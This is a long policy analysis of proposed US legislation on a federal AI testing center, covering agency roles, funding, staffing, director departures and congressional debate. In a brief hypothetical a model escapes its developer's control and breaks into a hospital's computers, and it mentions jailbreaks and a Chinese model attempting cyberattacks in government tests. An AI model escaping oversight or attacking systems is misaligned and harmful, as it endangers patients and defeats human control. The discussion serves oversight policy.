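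The accord also makes the Center's role less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what part government testing plays if the largest companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators.

### How a statute divides work

Congress has some standard ways of dividing work among agencies, which differ in how much say each agency gets. If a law requires one official to *consult* another, the first must ask for the second's view but can reject it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a company to shut down a model, but could issue the order over their objections.

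H.R. 9363 would have the under secretary who runs NIST define covered AI systems "in coordination with" the White House science office (OSTP), the Director of National Intelligence and CISA. Coordination usually involves more than asking for comments, but the bill has no rule for settling disagreements. If CISA wanted a broader definition than the others, the under secretary could probably publish the narrower one, because the bill gives nobody else a clear veto.

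H.R. 9363 doesn't use the term *concurrence*, which would give one agency a veto over another's action. Congress has used it elsewhere. For example, the Defense Department needs the secretary of state's concurrence to train and equip foreign forces under one of its main legal authorities. This keeps the two departments coordinated, but the State Department can delay a program by not answering.

Congress can also delegate a decision to a specific official. The FRONTIER Act would have a new under secretary license auditors, so a court could throw out a license that another official issued. The commerce secretary, who would appoint the under secretary, could presumably still dismiss them over a licensing decision.

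Finally, a law can guarantee an official a seat in meetings or a reporting line to someone above the official's boss. H.R. 9363 would give the Center's director both.

These consultation clauses are hard to enforce. Departments under the same president rarely sue each other, and a company can usually challenge only a final decision that affects it. Under H.R. 9363 the Center would make no binding decisions, so a failure to consult would hardly ever reach a court. Congress would have to notice the failure, which is presumably why the bill would require the commerce secretary to include information on the consultations in a yearly report.

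### H.R. 9363's version

The House Science Committee substitute would require the director to consult OSTP's director, the secretaries of energy, defense and homeland security, and "members of the intelligence community" when carrying out the Center's duties. The intelligence community has 18 members, including the NSA, so the director would presumably choose those with expertise in the subject. The list leaves out the Treasury, which helps lead the reviews under the June order, and the health department, which has expertise in biological risks, but the director would have to consult them too if they were relevant.

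Read literally, the clause would require all these consultations for every evaluation, even a routine test of a Chinese chatbot. A standing group would be more practical. The Center already has one in the TRAINS Taskforce, but the bill doesn't mention it, so a later administration could let it lapse.

H.R. 9363 would also require the Center to consult other agencies, but it wouldn't require them to consult the Center. Commerce's export control office could restrict a model without talking to its colleagues at NIST, even if they had tested it days earlier. The bill would therefore have allowed what Commerce did in June.

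The director's guaranteed seat might have helped a little. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy that the Executive Office of the President convenes. That office contains the National Security Council and OSTP, so the clause should cover their formal meetings on frontier models. But the clause might not have covered the dispute over Mythos and Fable, because an administration could say that a decision about two products isn't "policy", and much of the pressure on Commerce seems to have come outside formal meetings.

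The Force would be another awkward case. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, which suggests that the Executive Office convenes it, but Clayton's agency is outside that office. An administration could use this ambiguity to keep the director out. The drafters could prevent that by adding any group that the president creates to advise him on AI.

Even if a bill is well drafted and gives an official a seat on a council, the president can still make decisions elsewhere. Congress has named the members of the National Security Council by law since 1947, but Lyndon Johnson settled much of his Vietnam policy over Tuesday lunches with a few advisers.

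The reporting line may be more useful, because it would let the director send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council and OSTP. A commerce secretary who wanted to promote exports couldn't insist on approving them first. But the director wouldn't have to send anything, and the bill provides no similar line to Congress, which would get its yearly report from the secretary. The bill also wouldn't end the informal arrangement with the White House or stop its staff from asking for changes to a draft.

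### The study of moving the Center

H.R. 9363 would also let the commerce secretary study whether the Center should leave NIST. The study would compare moving the Center to another agency in the department with making it an agency of its own, and would recommend changes to its powers and funding. The secretary would have to send the study to the House Science and Senate Commerce committees within 30 days of finishing it.

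Under the bill, the secretary "may" conduct this study, although Transformer describes the bill as calling for it. Because the study is optional and has no deadline for starting, the secretary could ignore the clause. Moving the Center would presumably require another law, because the bill would place it in NIST.

If the Center moved within Commerce, it could go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The Center's testers would then work beside the officials who restricted Anthropic's models, making their results harder for those officials to overlook. But developers would have more reason to worry about what they showed the testers. A separate agency would avoid that problem, though a small one might not have much influence inside the department.

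The study wouldn't cover a move to another department. Two people familiar with talks in the House Science Committee told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered Energy, Defense and State. State seems the weakest candidate because its expertise is in diplomacy and it has little experience testing software. If Congress is seriously considering the other two, it should require a study that includes them and have someone other than the commerce secretary write it, since secretaries rarely recommend giving up part of their own department.

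### A model that can carry out serious cyberattacks

Suppose a developer as large as OpenAI finds on 1 June that its new model, which it plans to release on 1 July, can break into a power company's network without human help. Suppose also that whichever bill applies is in force and officials have written the necessary rules.

Under H.R. 9363, the developer wouldn't have to tell anyone. If the developer volunteered the model, the Center could test it with help from the NSA and the Energy Department and could alert other agencies. The developer could still release the model on 1 July.

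The commerce secretary might want to use export controls at that point, but H.R. 9363's confidentiality clause would probably stop the secretary from relying on what the developer had told the Center. The NSA might have the same facts if the developer had also submitted the model under the June order. That order calls for "appropriate" limits on how officials use such access but doesn't specify them. Whether the secretary could act might therefore depend on which office the evidence came from.

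If a developer found a dangerous ability in its own tests, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents probably wouldn't apply, because such a finding isn't an incident. The under secretary might learn about it from the developer's regular summary of risks from internal use, or only from the public report on the new model. The developer's auditor could find out sooner by reading company records, and would have 72 hours to warn the commerce secretary if a catastrophe seemed imminent. The developer would have to follow its own safety framework, which might not rule out releasing the model. In an emergency, the secretary could suspend it.

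Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would have to give the NSA its model and safety test results before release. The NSA would then have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to recommend changes such as restricting the model's access to hacking tools. If the NSA recommended nothing in that time, the developer could release the model unchanged.

The SAFE AI Act draft could get the information to officials fastest. It would reportedly place government evaluators inside the company, and they might see the test results on 1 June. The new regulator in Commerce would then evaluate the model, and the secretary could reportedly block its release.

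| | Who is told | Who tests | Who decides on release | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | The NSA, the Center or both, if the developer chooses | Whichever of them gets the model | The developer | Commerce, through export controls |
| H.R. 9363 | The Center, if the developer chooses, and the agencies it consults | The Center | The developer | Nobody under the bill |
| FRONTIER Act | The auditor and the under secretary, perhaps late | The developer and its auditor | The developer, within its own framework | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
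| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The NSA | The developer, after making the changes the NSA recommends in time | Presumably a court |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The new regulator | The new regulator | The developer, unless the commerce secretary blocks it | The commerce secretary, then presumably a court |

For this danger, the best arrangement would combine the SAFE AI Act's early access with the NSA's testers. The TRAINS Taskforce could supply the testers without a new law. But the commerce secretary would still make the final decision, and the June episode suggests that the secretary might not wait for the testers' results or give them much weight.

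None of this would protect the power company from flaws that the model had already found in its software. The June order sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to check such flaws and coordinate repairs, in voluntary cooperation with industry. H.R. 9363 doesn't mention the clearinghouse, but the Center could send findings there under its duty to support the exchange of information. Sending them automatically would be sensible, because developers of other models may soon find the same flaws.

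### Several reports on one incident

Suppose the developer loses control of the model in July and the model breaks into a hospital's computers. The FRONTIER Act would require a report to Commerce within 72 hours. The AI Kill Switch Act would require one to Homeland Security within 15 days, and the Force would expect one through Michael's system. The hospital might also have to report the attack to CISA under the 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

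The reports would also differ in which events they cover. Michael's system is meant to include jailbreaks, but under the FRONTIER Act a developer might not have to report one that hadn't yet caused harm. Defense officials could therefore learn of a new way around a model's safeguards that no one had reported to the regulator in Commerce.

The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November to be its main contact with Clayton's group and keep its own investigations from conflicting, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). But the department can't tell Commerce or Homeland Security what reports to collect.

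Under the 2022 law, a company can skip its report to CISA if another federal agency already requires a similar report on a similar schedule and has agreed to share it. The AI bills could copy that clause. They would also need a common definition of an incident, or companies would still have to work out which events belong in which report.

### Conflicting orders

If Congress passed more than one of these bills, agencies could give a developer incompatible instructions. The NSA might want the developer to remove a model's hacking ability before release. But the June order tells Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Those organizations might want the same ability so they can find flaws in their own systems before criminals do.

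A developer can often satisfy both agencies, in this case by giving the full model to selected defenders and a restricted one to everyone else. That wouldn't work if Homeland Security ordered a complete shutdown while Commerce wanted the model to keep running because hospitals depended on it.

A 1979 executive order sends legal disputes between departments to the attorney general. This would help decide which department had the power to act, but Justice Department lawyers are poorly placed to judge whether a model is too dangerous to run. The White House would probably settle that question, with or without the Center.

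Requiring both secretaries to agree to every order would prevent contradictory orders, but in an emergency a delay by one department could leave a dangerous model running. A better rule would let either secretary act alone for a few days and require the other's agreement to continue. Congress should also decide which order a company must follow if the two conflict during that time.

### A president who goes around the statutory body

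Congress can create an office and give it duties, but it can't make a president listen to that office. Trump gave the June reviews mainly to the Treasury and the security agencies, though he could have used the Center, and in October he set up a new group with no leader from Commerce. He could do both again under H.R. 9363. The Center would attend some meetings, but the most influential officials could meet without it.

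There is a reasonable case for leaving the president this freedom. Voters hold him responsible for national security, and he may need to act on intelligence that the Center's staff haven't seen. A law that made every decision wait for a small office in NIST could do real harm if that office was short-staffed.

Congress's compromise for foreign takeovers of American companies requires a threat analysis but leaves the decision to people other than the analysts. The Director of National Intelligence must analyze the threat from each deal under review. A committee led by the Treasury then examines the deal, and the president can prohibit it.

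The same approach would work for frontier models. Before restricting a model, any department would have to get a written assessment from the Center. If the danger was urgent, it could restrict the model first and get the assessment within a week. The department would then send the assessment to the congressional committees, in classified form if necessary, with its reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. The president could still overrule the Center's experts, but Congress would know that he had.

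## Would a statute secure the body's money, staff and independence?

H.R. 9363 would secure the Center's existence for five years, but not its budget, its director or its freedom to publish. Congress would still decide the budget separately. The Commerce secretary would choose and could dismiss the director, who would decide whether to publish an evaluation. Between April and July 2026 the Center lost two directors and had to stop publishing most of its assessments, so we can check which of the bill's clauses would have made a difference.

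### What the Center has to spend

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the Center for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Roll Call reported. NIST could spend less than that. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the Center received the same amount in each of the two previous years. Its appropriation stayed flat while the number of developers with testing agreements rose from two to five.

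The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan instead gives the Center's "current" appropriation as $15 million, but $5 million of that is loan money. Transformer reports that the Center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to agencies' technology. The Center therefore has about $15 million a year while the loan lasts and $10 million afterwards, and it may have to repay the loan.

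| | Amount a year | Period | Total | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Money Congress has provided |
| Technology Modernization Fund | $5 million | Two years | $10 million | A loan |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Fiscal 2027–2032 | $120 million | An authorization |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | Fiscal 2027–2029 | $300 million | An authorization, with fees on top |

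H.R. 9363 would authorize twice the current appropriation, but only a third more than the Center now has when the loan is counted. The draft's $100 million would also have to pay for licensing auditors and reading their reports, leaving less for other work.

### Why an authorization guarantees none of it

An authorization sets a funding target that Congress's appropriations committees can ignore. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9 billion.

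Congress can also provide money without an authorization, as it has for the Center. An authorization would still help a little, because House rules let members object to spending that no law has authorized, although the House often waives those rules. Supporters who want the Center to have at least $20 million need an appropriations act with "not less than" in place of the current act's "up to".

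The U.S. House discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would give the Center one source of money that appropriators wouldn't control. The Center's director could charge fees to licensed auditors and large developers, and spend them "without further appropriation". The fees could pay for all the Center's duties, including testing models. The Food and Drug Administration gets a large part of its budget from similar fees.

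Developers would then be paying the people who test their models, but they couldn't withhold the money after a bad result because the law would require them to pay. The bigger drawback is delay, because the director would have to set the fees through a formal rule with public comment. The draft would expire after three years, so the Center might collect fees for only two of them. H.R. 9363 does not include fees.

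### The amendments that Obernolte withdrew

When the House Science Committee marked up Rep. Jay Obernolte's bill on 25 June, he called its $20 million a year "insufficient" for the Center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to authorize $100 million. He also offered an amendment to remove the limit on how many "critical technical experts" the Center could hire.

He withdrew both. Roll Call quotes him as saying that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much" money the Center needed, and that he would have a better idea when the bill was ready for the House floor. He gave a similar reason on hiring, saying that the right number of experts wasn't clear yet.

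The chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure but wanted to authorize the Center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". He promised to work with the sponsors to get the number right. Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million, FedScoop reported.

The chairman and the senior Democrat both favored more money, so the obstacle was probably outside the committee. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reports that a procedural rule stops bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the Center. Its sources said the rule stopped the amendments before they were formally introduced. Roll Call reports that a member offered amendments and then withdrew them. Its account is more likely to be right about what happened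 in committee, but the ceiling would explain Babin's worry about the bill's progress.

Obernolte returned to the subject at a hearing in July, the day after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. He told Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that the real need would be "closer to $100 million a year". He hasn't explained publicly how he got this figure. The Great American AI Act draft gives the same figure, although H.R. 9363 would give the Center much less to do. Congress could settle the matter by asking the Center how many models it expects to test each year and what a full evaluation costs.

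### The cap of 15 experts

People who can find dangerous abilities in frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build those models than in government. Kratsios told Obernolte that the Center should be able to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", and that this takes money.

H.R. 9363 would help with pay. The House Science Committee's substitute would let the Commerce secretary hire scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the usual federal rules on appointments and pay. The secretary could pay them up to the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000, while the ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. A frontier laboratory may still offer several times as much, but the higher limit could matter to people who want to do the work and need more than the ordinary scale allows.

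The secretary could appoint no more than 15 people this way. Paying all 15 the highest salary would cost over $4 million a year before benefits, more than a fifth of the $20 million budget. Raising the cap without raising the budget would therefore achieve little, which is why Obernolte's two amendments belonged together.

The cap also contains a drafting mistake. It applies to personnel hired under "this subsection", but the same subsection also lets the secretary appoint the Center's ordinary officers and employees. Read literally, the bill would let the secretary appoint only 15 people of any kind, though the secretary could still move existing NIST staff to the Center. This limit is almost certainly unintended, and replacing "subsection" with "paragraph" would fix it.

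The Great American AI Act draft has the same pay limit but no cap. It would also repeal NIST's separate limit on hiring experts, which H.R. 9363 would leave in place.

### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with much more money. Transformer reports that the institute has almost six times the Center's funding, while the Associated Press reports about eight times. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer puts the Center's budget at $15 million and the Associated Press puts it at $10 million. The institute has given its own funding as £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million.

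By that measure, $20 million for the Center would be less than a quarter of the British institute's budget, and $100 million would slightly exceed it. The institute has reported having more than 100 technical staff. According to Transformer, it has over three times as many staff as the Center, which suggests that the Center has only a few dozen people.

Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the Center. Funding probably explains some of this difference. But the Center may also have reported flaws only in private, so the documents are a poor measure of its skill.

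The British institute has no statute of its own either. It is part of a government department, and ministers could reorganize it at any time. Its budget is larger because successive governments have wanted to fund it, and H.R. 9363 cannot ensure that Congress or the president will want to do the same.

### Two directors in four months

The Center's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 after about a year, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but he was out after four days.

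There are two accounts of Burns's removal. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, which summarizes the Post's report, notes that Burns's LinkedIn profile listed the Anthropic job.

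The Post's account is more convincing because it gives a reason for dropping someone who had just started. It also makes the episode worse for recruitment. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for a frontier developer. They now know they could lose the job because of that, and higher pay won't do much to reassure them.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Commerce confirmed his resignation on 20 July, three months after his appointment. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. That may be true, but Commerce's April statement to Mitchell announced Fall as "the next Director" and didn't describe the appointment as temporary.

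Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as the Center's acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but on 8 November the Associated Press reported that the Center still didn't have one. By then, the White House planned to bring in three of the Center's senior officials, according to CNA.

### The halt to published assessments

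In early June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the Center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out Trump's new executive order on AI. This account comes from Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

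According to the same report, White House officials had also told the Center in May to remove the announcement of its newest testing agreements until the order was finished.

The Center still publishes research, although the Associated Press says it has stopped. In July, NIST published the Center and the British institute's preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In their tests, the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The Center has since published guidance on preparing for incidents.

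But some findings seem to be missing. Khanna (2026), a letter from Rep. Ro Khanna, cites reports that the Center no longer publishes what it finds about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center to study this and publish the results "as appropriate".

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model breaks into power companies would help criminals as well as defenders. It is less clear how hiding a Chinese chatbot's answers to questions about Tiananmen Square would improve security.

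### The letters from Congress

Sen. Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked about the missing reports in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Budd 2026), before August, when the Associated Press says Congress's questions began. He supported a larger role for the NSA and asked them to let the Center work alongside it and to allow publication "to the extent possible". Budd argued that published evaluations help American researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

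On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the sudden limits on access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They argued that a predictable way to evaluate frontier models "requires a statutory framework", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They wanted an answer within 30 days.

Khanna's letter of 13 August deals most directly with the Center's independence. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the deleted announcement and the halt to assessments. He also asked how Commerce would measure the risks of Chinese models while the Center had no permanent director, and set a deadline of 1 September. In one question he assumes that the White House forced Fall out, but elsewhere he says that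 Fall resigned.

Letters like these have no legal force, and members of the minority party can't issue subpoenas by themselves. Starting in January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand documents, with or without a statute for the Center.

### Would Senate confirmation have helped?

Under H.R. 9363, the Commerce secretary would appoint the director through the under secretary who runs NIST. The director would need enough experience to give "advice and leadership", experience that almost any senior official could claim. The Future of AI Innovation Act would also leave the choice to the secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and so would the Great American AI Act draft. Lutnick could have appointed Burns and Fall under any of the three.

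If the post had required Senate confirmation, the White House would have had to nominate Burns, and someone would have checked his background first. He might never have been chosen, but he wouldn't have lost the job in his first week. Senators could also have asked Fall whether he planned to stay.

Confirmation often takes months, though, and the Center already has trouble keeping a permanent director. A president can also leave an acting official in a vacant post for a long time. Appointment by the secretary is reasonable for an office that only tests and advises, provided the law requires the secretary to act promptly. H.R. 9363 gives the secretary three months to appoint the first director but sets no deadline for replacing one. Even if the bill had been in force in July, Commerce could have left Raman in charge indefinitely.

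### Would protection from dismissal have helped?

None of these three bills would limit the secretary's power to dismiss the director. Congress could add a clause allowing dismissal only for a stated cause, such as neglect or misconduct. A previous job that the director hadn't hidden wouldn't qualify, so the clause would have made it much harder to remove Burns. It wouldn't have kept Fall, because it can't stop a director from resigning. It might not have protected Burns either if he had agreed to resign when asked.

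The Supreme Court has become less willing to accept such limits. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it struck down a limit that protected the single head of a powerful regulator from removal, but it left more room for protecting lower officials with narrow duties. A director without regulatory power, as under H.R. 9363, would therefore be easier to protect than one who licenses auditors, as under the Great American AI Act draft.

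A weaker rule would make the secretary give Congress written reasons before dismissing a director. Congress already requires 30 days' notice before the dismissal of inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without that notice. A judge later found that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them. The rule would still be worth having, because most administrations would follow it and any violation would be public.

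The staff would need protection as well. CISA has had its own statute since 2018 and a director whom the Senate must confirm. Trump fired its first director, Chris Krebs, after Krebs vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cites a source who said Trump still associates the agency with Krebs. CISA has lost many staff to buyouts and budget cuts, and Trump's latest budget proposed cutting up to $707 million more. The statute has kept CISA open, but it couldn't stop a president who disliked the agency from shrinking it.

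### Would a duty to publish have helped?

H.R. 9363 would let the director publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". The nearly identical discretion in the AI Action Plan didn't prevent the halt. Because the bill would put the director's discretion into law, Cairncross would have had no formal right to forbid publication, but a director whom the secretary can dismiss would probably have listened to him anyway.

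Under the bill, the Center's publications should also go through NIST's internal review where practicable. This could discourage officials from rewriting a report, but it can't help if the director never submits one. H.R. 8516 would let staff complain anonymously about pressure, which might at least have put the June instruction on record.

The Great American AI Act draft comes closer to imposing a real duty to publish. The body's director would have to publish periodic summaries of audit findings, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger national security or public safety. The summaries would combine results from several audits, so readers might not learn which company had a problem. The draft also sets no schedule for publishing them.

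A duty to publish would have done more than any other change to prevent what happened in June. It shouldn't cover every test, because developers would stop volunteering unreleased models if the Center had to publish the faults it found in them. Congress could limit the duty to models that are already on the market or have publicly downloadable weights, and give the Center 90 days to publish an unclassified summary. If the director considered a summary too dangerous to publish, the Center would send the full assessment to the congressional committees with the reasons. Budd's request to publish as much as possible would then have some legal force.

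### Would a yearly report have helped?

H.R. 9363 would require the Commerce secretary to report to two congressional committees every year on the Center's budget, its goals, gaps in its staff, and new AI capabilities that affect security. The staffing section could be useful because it would have to include recommendations on recruiting and keeping people. But the secretary wouldn't have to explain why a director left or why the Center had stopped publishing.

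The report would also come late. It would be due 90 days after the president submits a budget, which normally happens in February or later. Congress might therefore not read about a June halt until the following May. The first deadline has already passed, because the bill ties the first report to the fiscal 2027 budget, which Trump submitted last spring at the latest. The first report would probably come in 2027.

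Under the Great American AI Act draft, the Center's director, rather than the secretary, would send the report. This is better because the secretary would be a poor judge of a dispute between the Center and the secretary's own office. It would be better still to require notice to the committees within 30 days whenever the director leaves or another official stops a publication, since Budd and Khanna had to rely on newspapers to learn of both.

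### The law would end before its funding does

H.R. 9363 would authorize money for six fiscal years, through 30 September 2032, but the whole section, including that authorization, would expire five years after enactment. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the section would expire on 20 December 2031, less than three months into fiscal 2032. The two end dates would match only if the bill became law at the end of September 2027.

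The Great American AI Act draft has the opposite problem. If it became law on the same day, its section on the Center would last until December 2029, but its authorization would run only through September 2029. This gap matters less because the Center could keep spending its fees and any leftover money.

An expiry date has some merit for a technology that changes fast, since it makes Congress review the law. The Center wouldn't have to close when the section expired, because Commerce could keep running it on the same basis as now if Congress kept funding it.

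When the law expired, the secretary would lose the special authority to hire and pay experts, so recruitment could slow well before the final year. The bill's protection for companies' information would also end, and the bill has no provision for material that developers had already handed over. Trade secrets would still be exempt from public records requests under the general law, but a regulator might be free to use the rest. A developer's lawyers would notice this in about the fourth year and might advise the company to share less. The drafters could avoid that by stating that the protection continues for anything a company supplied while the law was in force.

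## What have members of Congress objected to, and how have sponsors replied?

Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made many of the arguments against a federal AI testing body in July 2024. He said it would lead to regulation, promote left-wing ideas and help China by holding American companies back. Many Democrats now complain that a voluntary body would be too weak. The dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws seems to have delayed a statute more than these disagreements have.

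### The 2024 markup

Sens. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young sponsored S. 4178, the first version of the Future of AI Innovation Act. The committee pulled the bill from a markup planned for May 2024, according to DLA Piper (2024), and took it up on 31 July. Axios (2024) reported on 30 July that Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments.

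One of them would have replaced the whole bill. It would have put a 10-year moratorium on AI regulations from President Biden's executive order or from his AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published in 2022. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department.

Reports of the vote differ. Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024) says the committee voted 14–12 along party lines against an amendment to rescind Biden's order. A December article in Axios (2024) says no other senator supported the replacement amendment. If both articles describe the same amendment, the exact 14–12 count is more believable. Axios may have been relying on its earlier report that the amendment had no cosponsors.

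Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) reports that the committee adopted two of Cruz's amendments. One would have stopped federal agencies from requiring AI policies that promote critical race theory. The other would have kept people linked to big technology companies from working on AI policy. MeriTalk reports "at least one" success and describes only the first amendment.

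The committee then approved S. 4178 by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), so there is no count of its opponents. The same day, members voted 19–7 for the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers shared computing resources. Opposition to S. 4178 may have been similarly limited.

### Why neither chamber's bill became law

Supporters hoped to attach S. 4178 or its House counterpart, H.R. 9497, to a bill that Congress had to pass. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the House bill, was "highly confident" that at least part of it would advance, perhaps in the annual defense bill, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a letter supporting the effort.

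Axios reported that a few Republican senators, including Cruz, kept the bill out of must-pass legislation. Cruz considered it an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, said he had agreed with House Speaker Mike Johnson to finish AI legislation that year, but Senate Republicans backed out after the election. They had good reason to wait, since Cruz was about to become committee chairman and the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order.

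Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the full Senate on 18 December, according to the bill's official record, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). Congress passed the defense bill the same day. In *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024), the law firm Mintz expected that bill's AI provisions, mostly about the military's own use of AI, to be the only ones Congress passed. Both bills on the Center lapsed two weeks later.

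Young said that he would happily rename the bill and that nobody had offered "a substantive objection". He was wrong about that, since Cruz had made several objections that renaming the bill wouldn't address.

### A voluntary body could grow into a regulator

Cruz told the committee that Biden had put NIST in charge of developing "standards by which to regulate AI". He said S. 4178 would codify "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by political officials and people from big technology companies. According to MeriTalk, Cantwell and Young replied that the standards would be voluntary.

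The sponsors' reply was fair, but voluntary standards can become compulsory later. In 2017, for example, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework. Nextgov reports that S. 4178 would have required developers to assess their environmental impact, and that the committee rejected Cruz's attempt to remove that requirement. If that report is right, the sponsors' description of the bill as voluntary was incomplete.

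H.R. 9363 addresses Cruz's criticism most clearly, because it would deny the director any regulatory power and would expire after five years. S. 3952, the 2026 version of the Senate bill, would have the Government Accountability Office review federal regulations that may hinder AI innovation, according to MeriTalk.

The Great American AI Act draft would do what Cruz feared by having the Center license auditors and supervise their work. Obernolte is behind both texts, so a colleague could doubt that he wants the Center to stay voluntary. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by giving the regulatory work to a different official.

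Cruz also objected that S. 4178 would let officials "backdoor" European regulations into American policy through international agreements. Cantwell answered that such agreements are nonbinding and help the United States promote its interests abroad. Cruz proposed an amendment requiring both chambers to approve any agreement on AI policy, but it failed, with Young the only Republican to vote against it, according to Communications Daily. This concern applies less to H.R. 9363 than to S. 3952, which would direct NIST to seek international coalitions on standards.

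Cruz's complaint about technology companies has been harder to answer. A Senate Republican aide told Axios in 2024 that the Biden administration's hiring of people from the industry showed regulatory capture, meaning companies had gained control of their regulator. S. 3952 would require oversight and audits of temporary fellows, which looks like a milder version of Cruz's amendment. Oversight and audits are better than excluding people with industry experience, because the Center needs staff who have worked on frontier models.

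### "Safety" could be used to police ideology

At the 2024 markup, Cruz criticized NIST's guidance on generative AI for treating misinformation, environmental impacts and "historical, societal and systemic biases" as risks. His amendment on race and sex, which was adopted, would have addressed part of his objection by having the White House science office tell agencies what to leave out of their AI policies.

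Cantwell replied that AI was creating real threats, such as companies using people's data to charge them discriminatory prices. This probably didn't reassure Cruz, who was objecting to that kind of work. But the point about consumer protection was reasonable, since unfair pricing can cost customers money regardless of anyone's views on critical race theory.

H.R. 9363 mostly addresses Cruz's objection by leaving out "safety" and focusing on security threats, though a future director could still study bias. The Great American AI Act draft addresses speech more directly. It would have the Commerce Department study how federal agencies deal with AI platforms over content moderation and model outputs, and how this might affect speech protected by the First Amendment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Congress would learn about improper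 pressure from the study, but the study wouldn't stop it.

A complete ban on judging the political content of models' answers would stop the Center from studying propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which is one of its tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan. Congress would do better to forbid officials from pressuring developers over lawful speech, while still letting the Center describe models' answers.

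### A voluntary body would be too weak

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, who wants compulsory reviews by the NSA, has made this objection most specifically. Others go much further. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation in November 2026 to slow AI development, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", Common Dreams reported. Rep. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants Democrats to begin the new Congress with a pause on advanced AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

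Sen. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts doesn't trust the companies to police themselves. Her objection applies to the Center's agreements, which depend on the good faith of the companies that sign them.

Obernolte and Trahan defended their draft in a Bloomberg Government opinion piece, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They wrote that it had penalties and outside audits to make developers follow their own safety plans, but avoided "a one-size-fits-all approach" that would slow innovation. H.R. 9363 has none of those penalties, so this defense doesn't apply to it.

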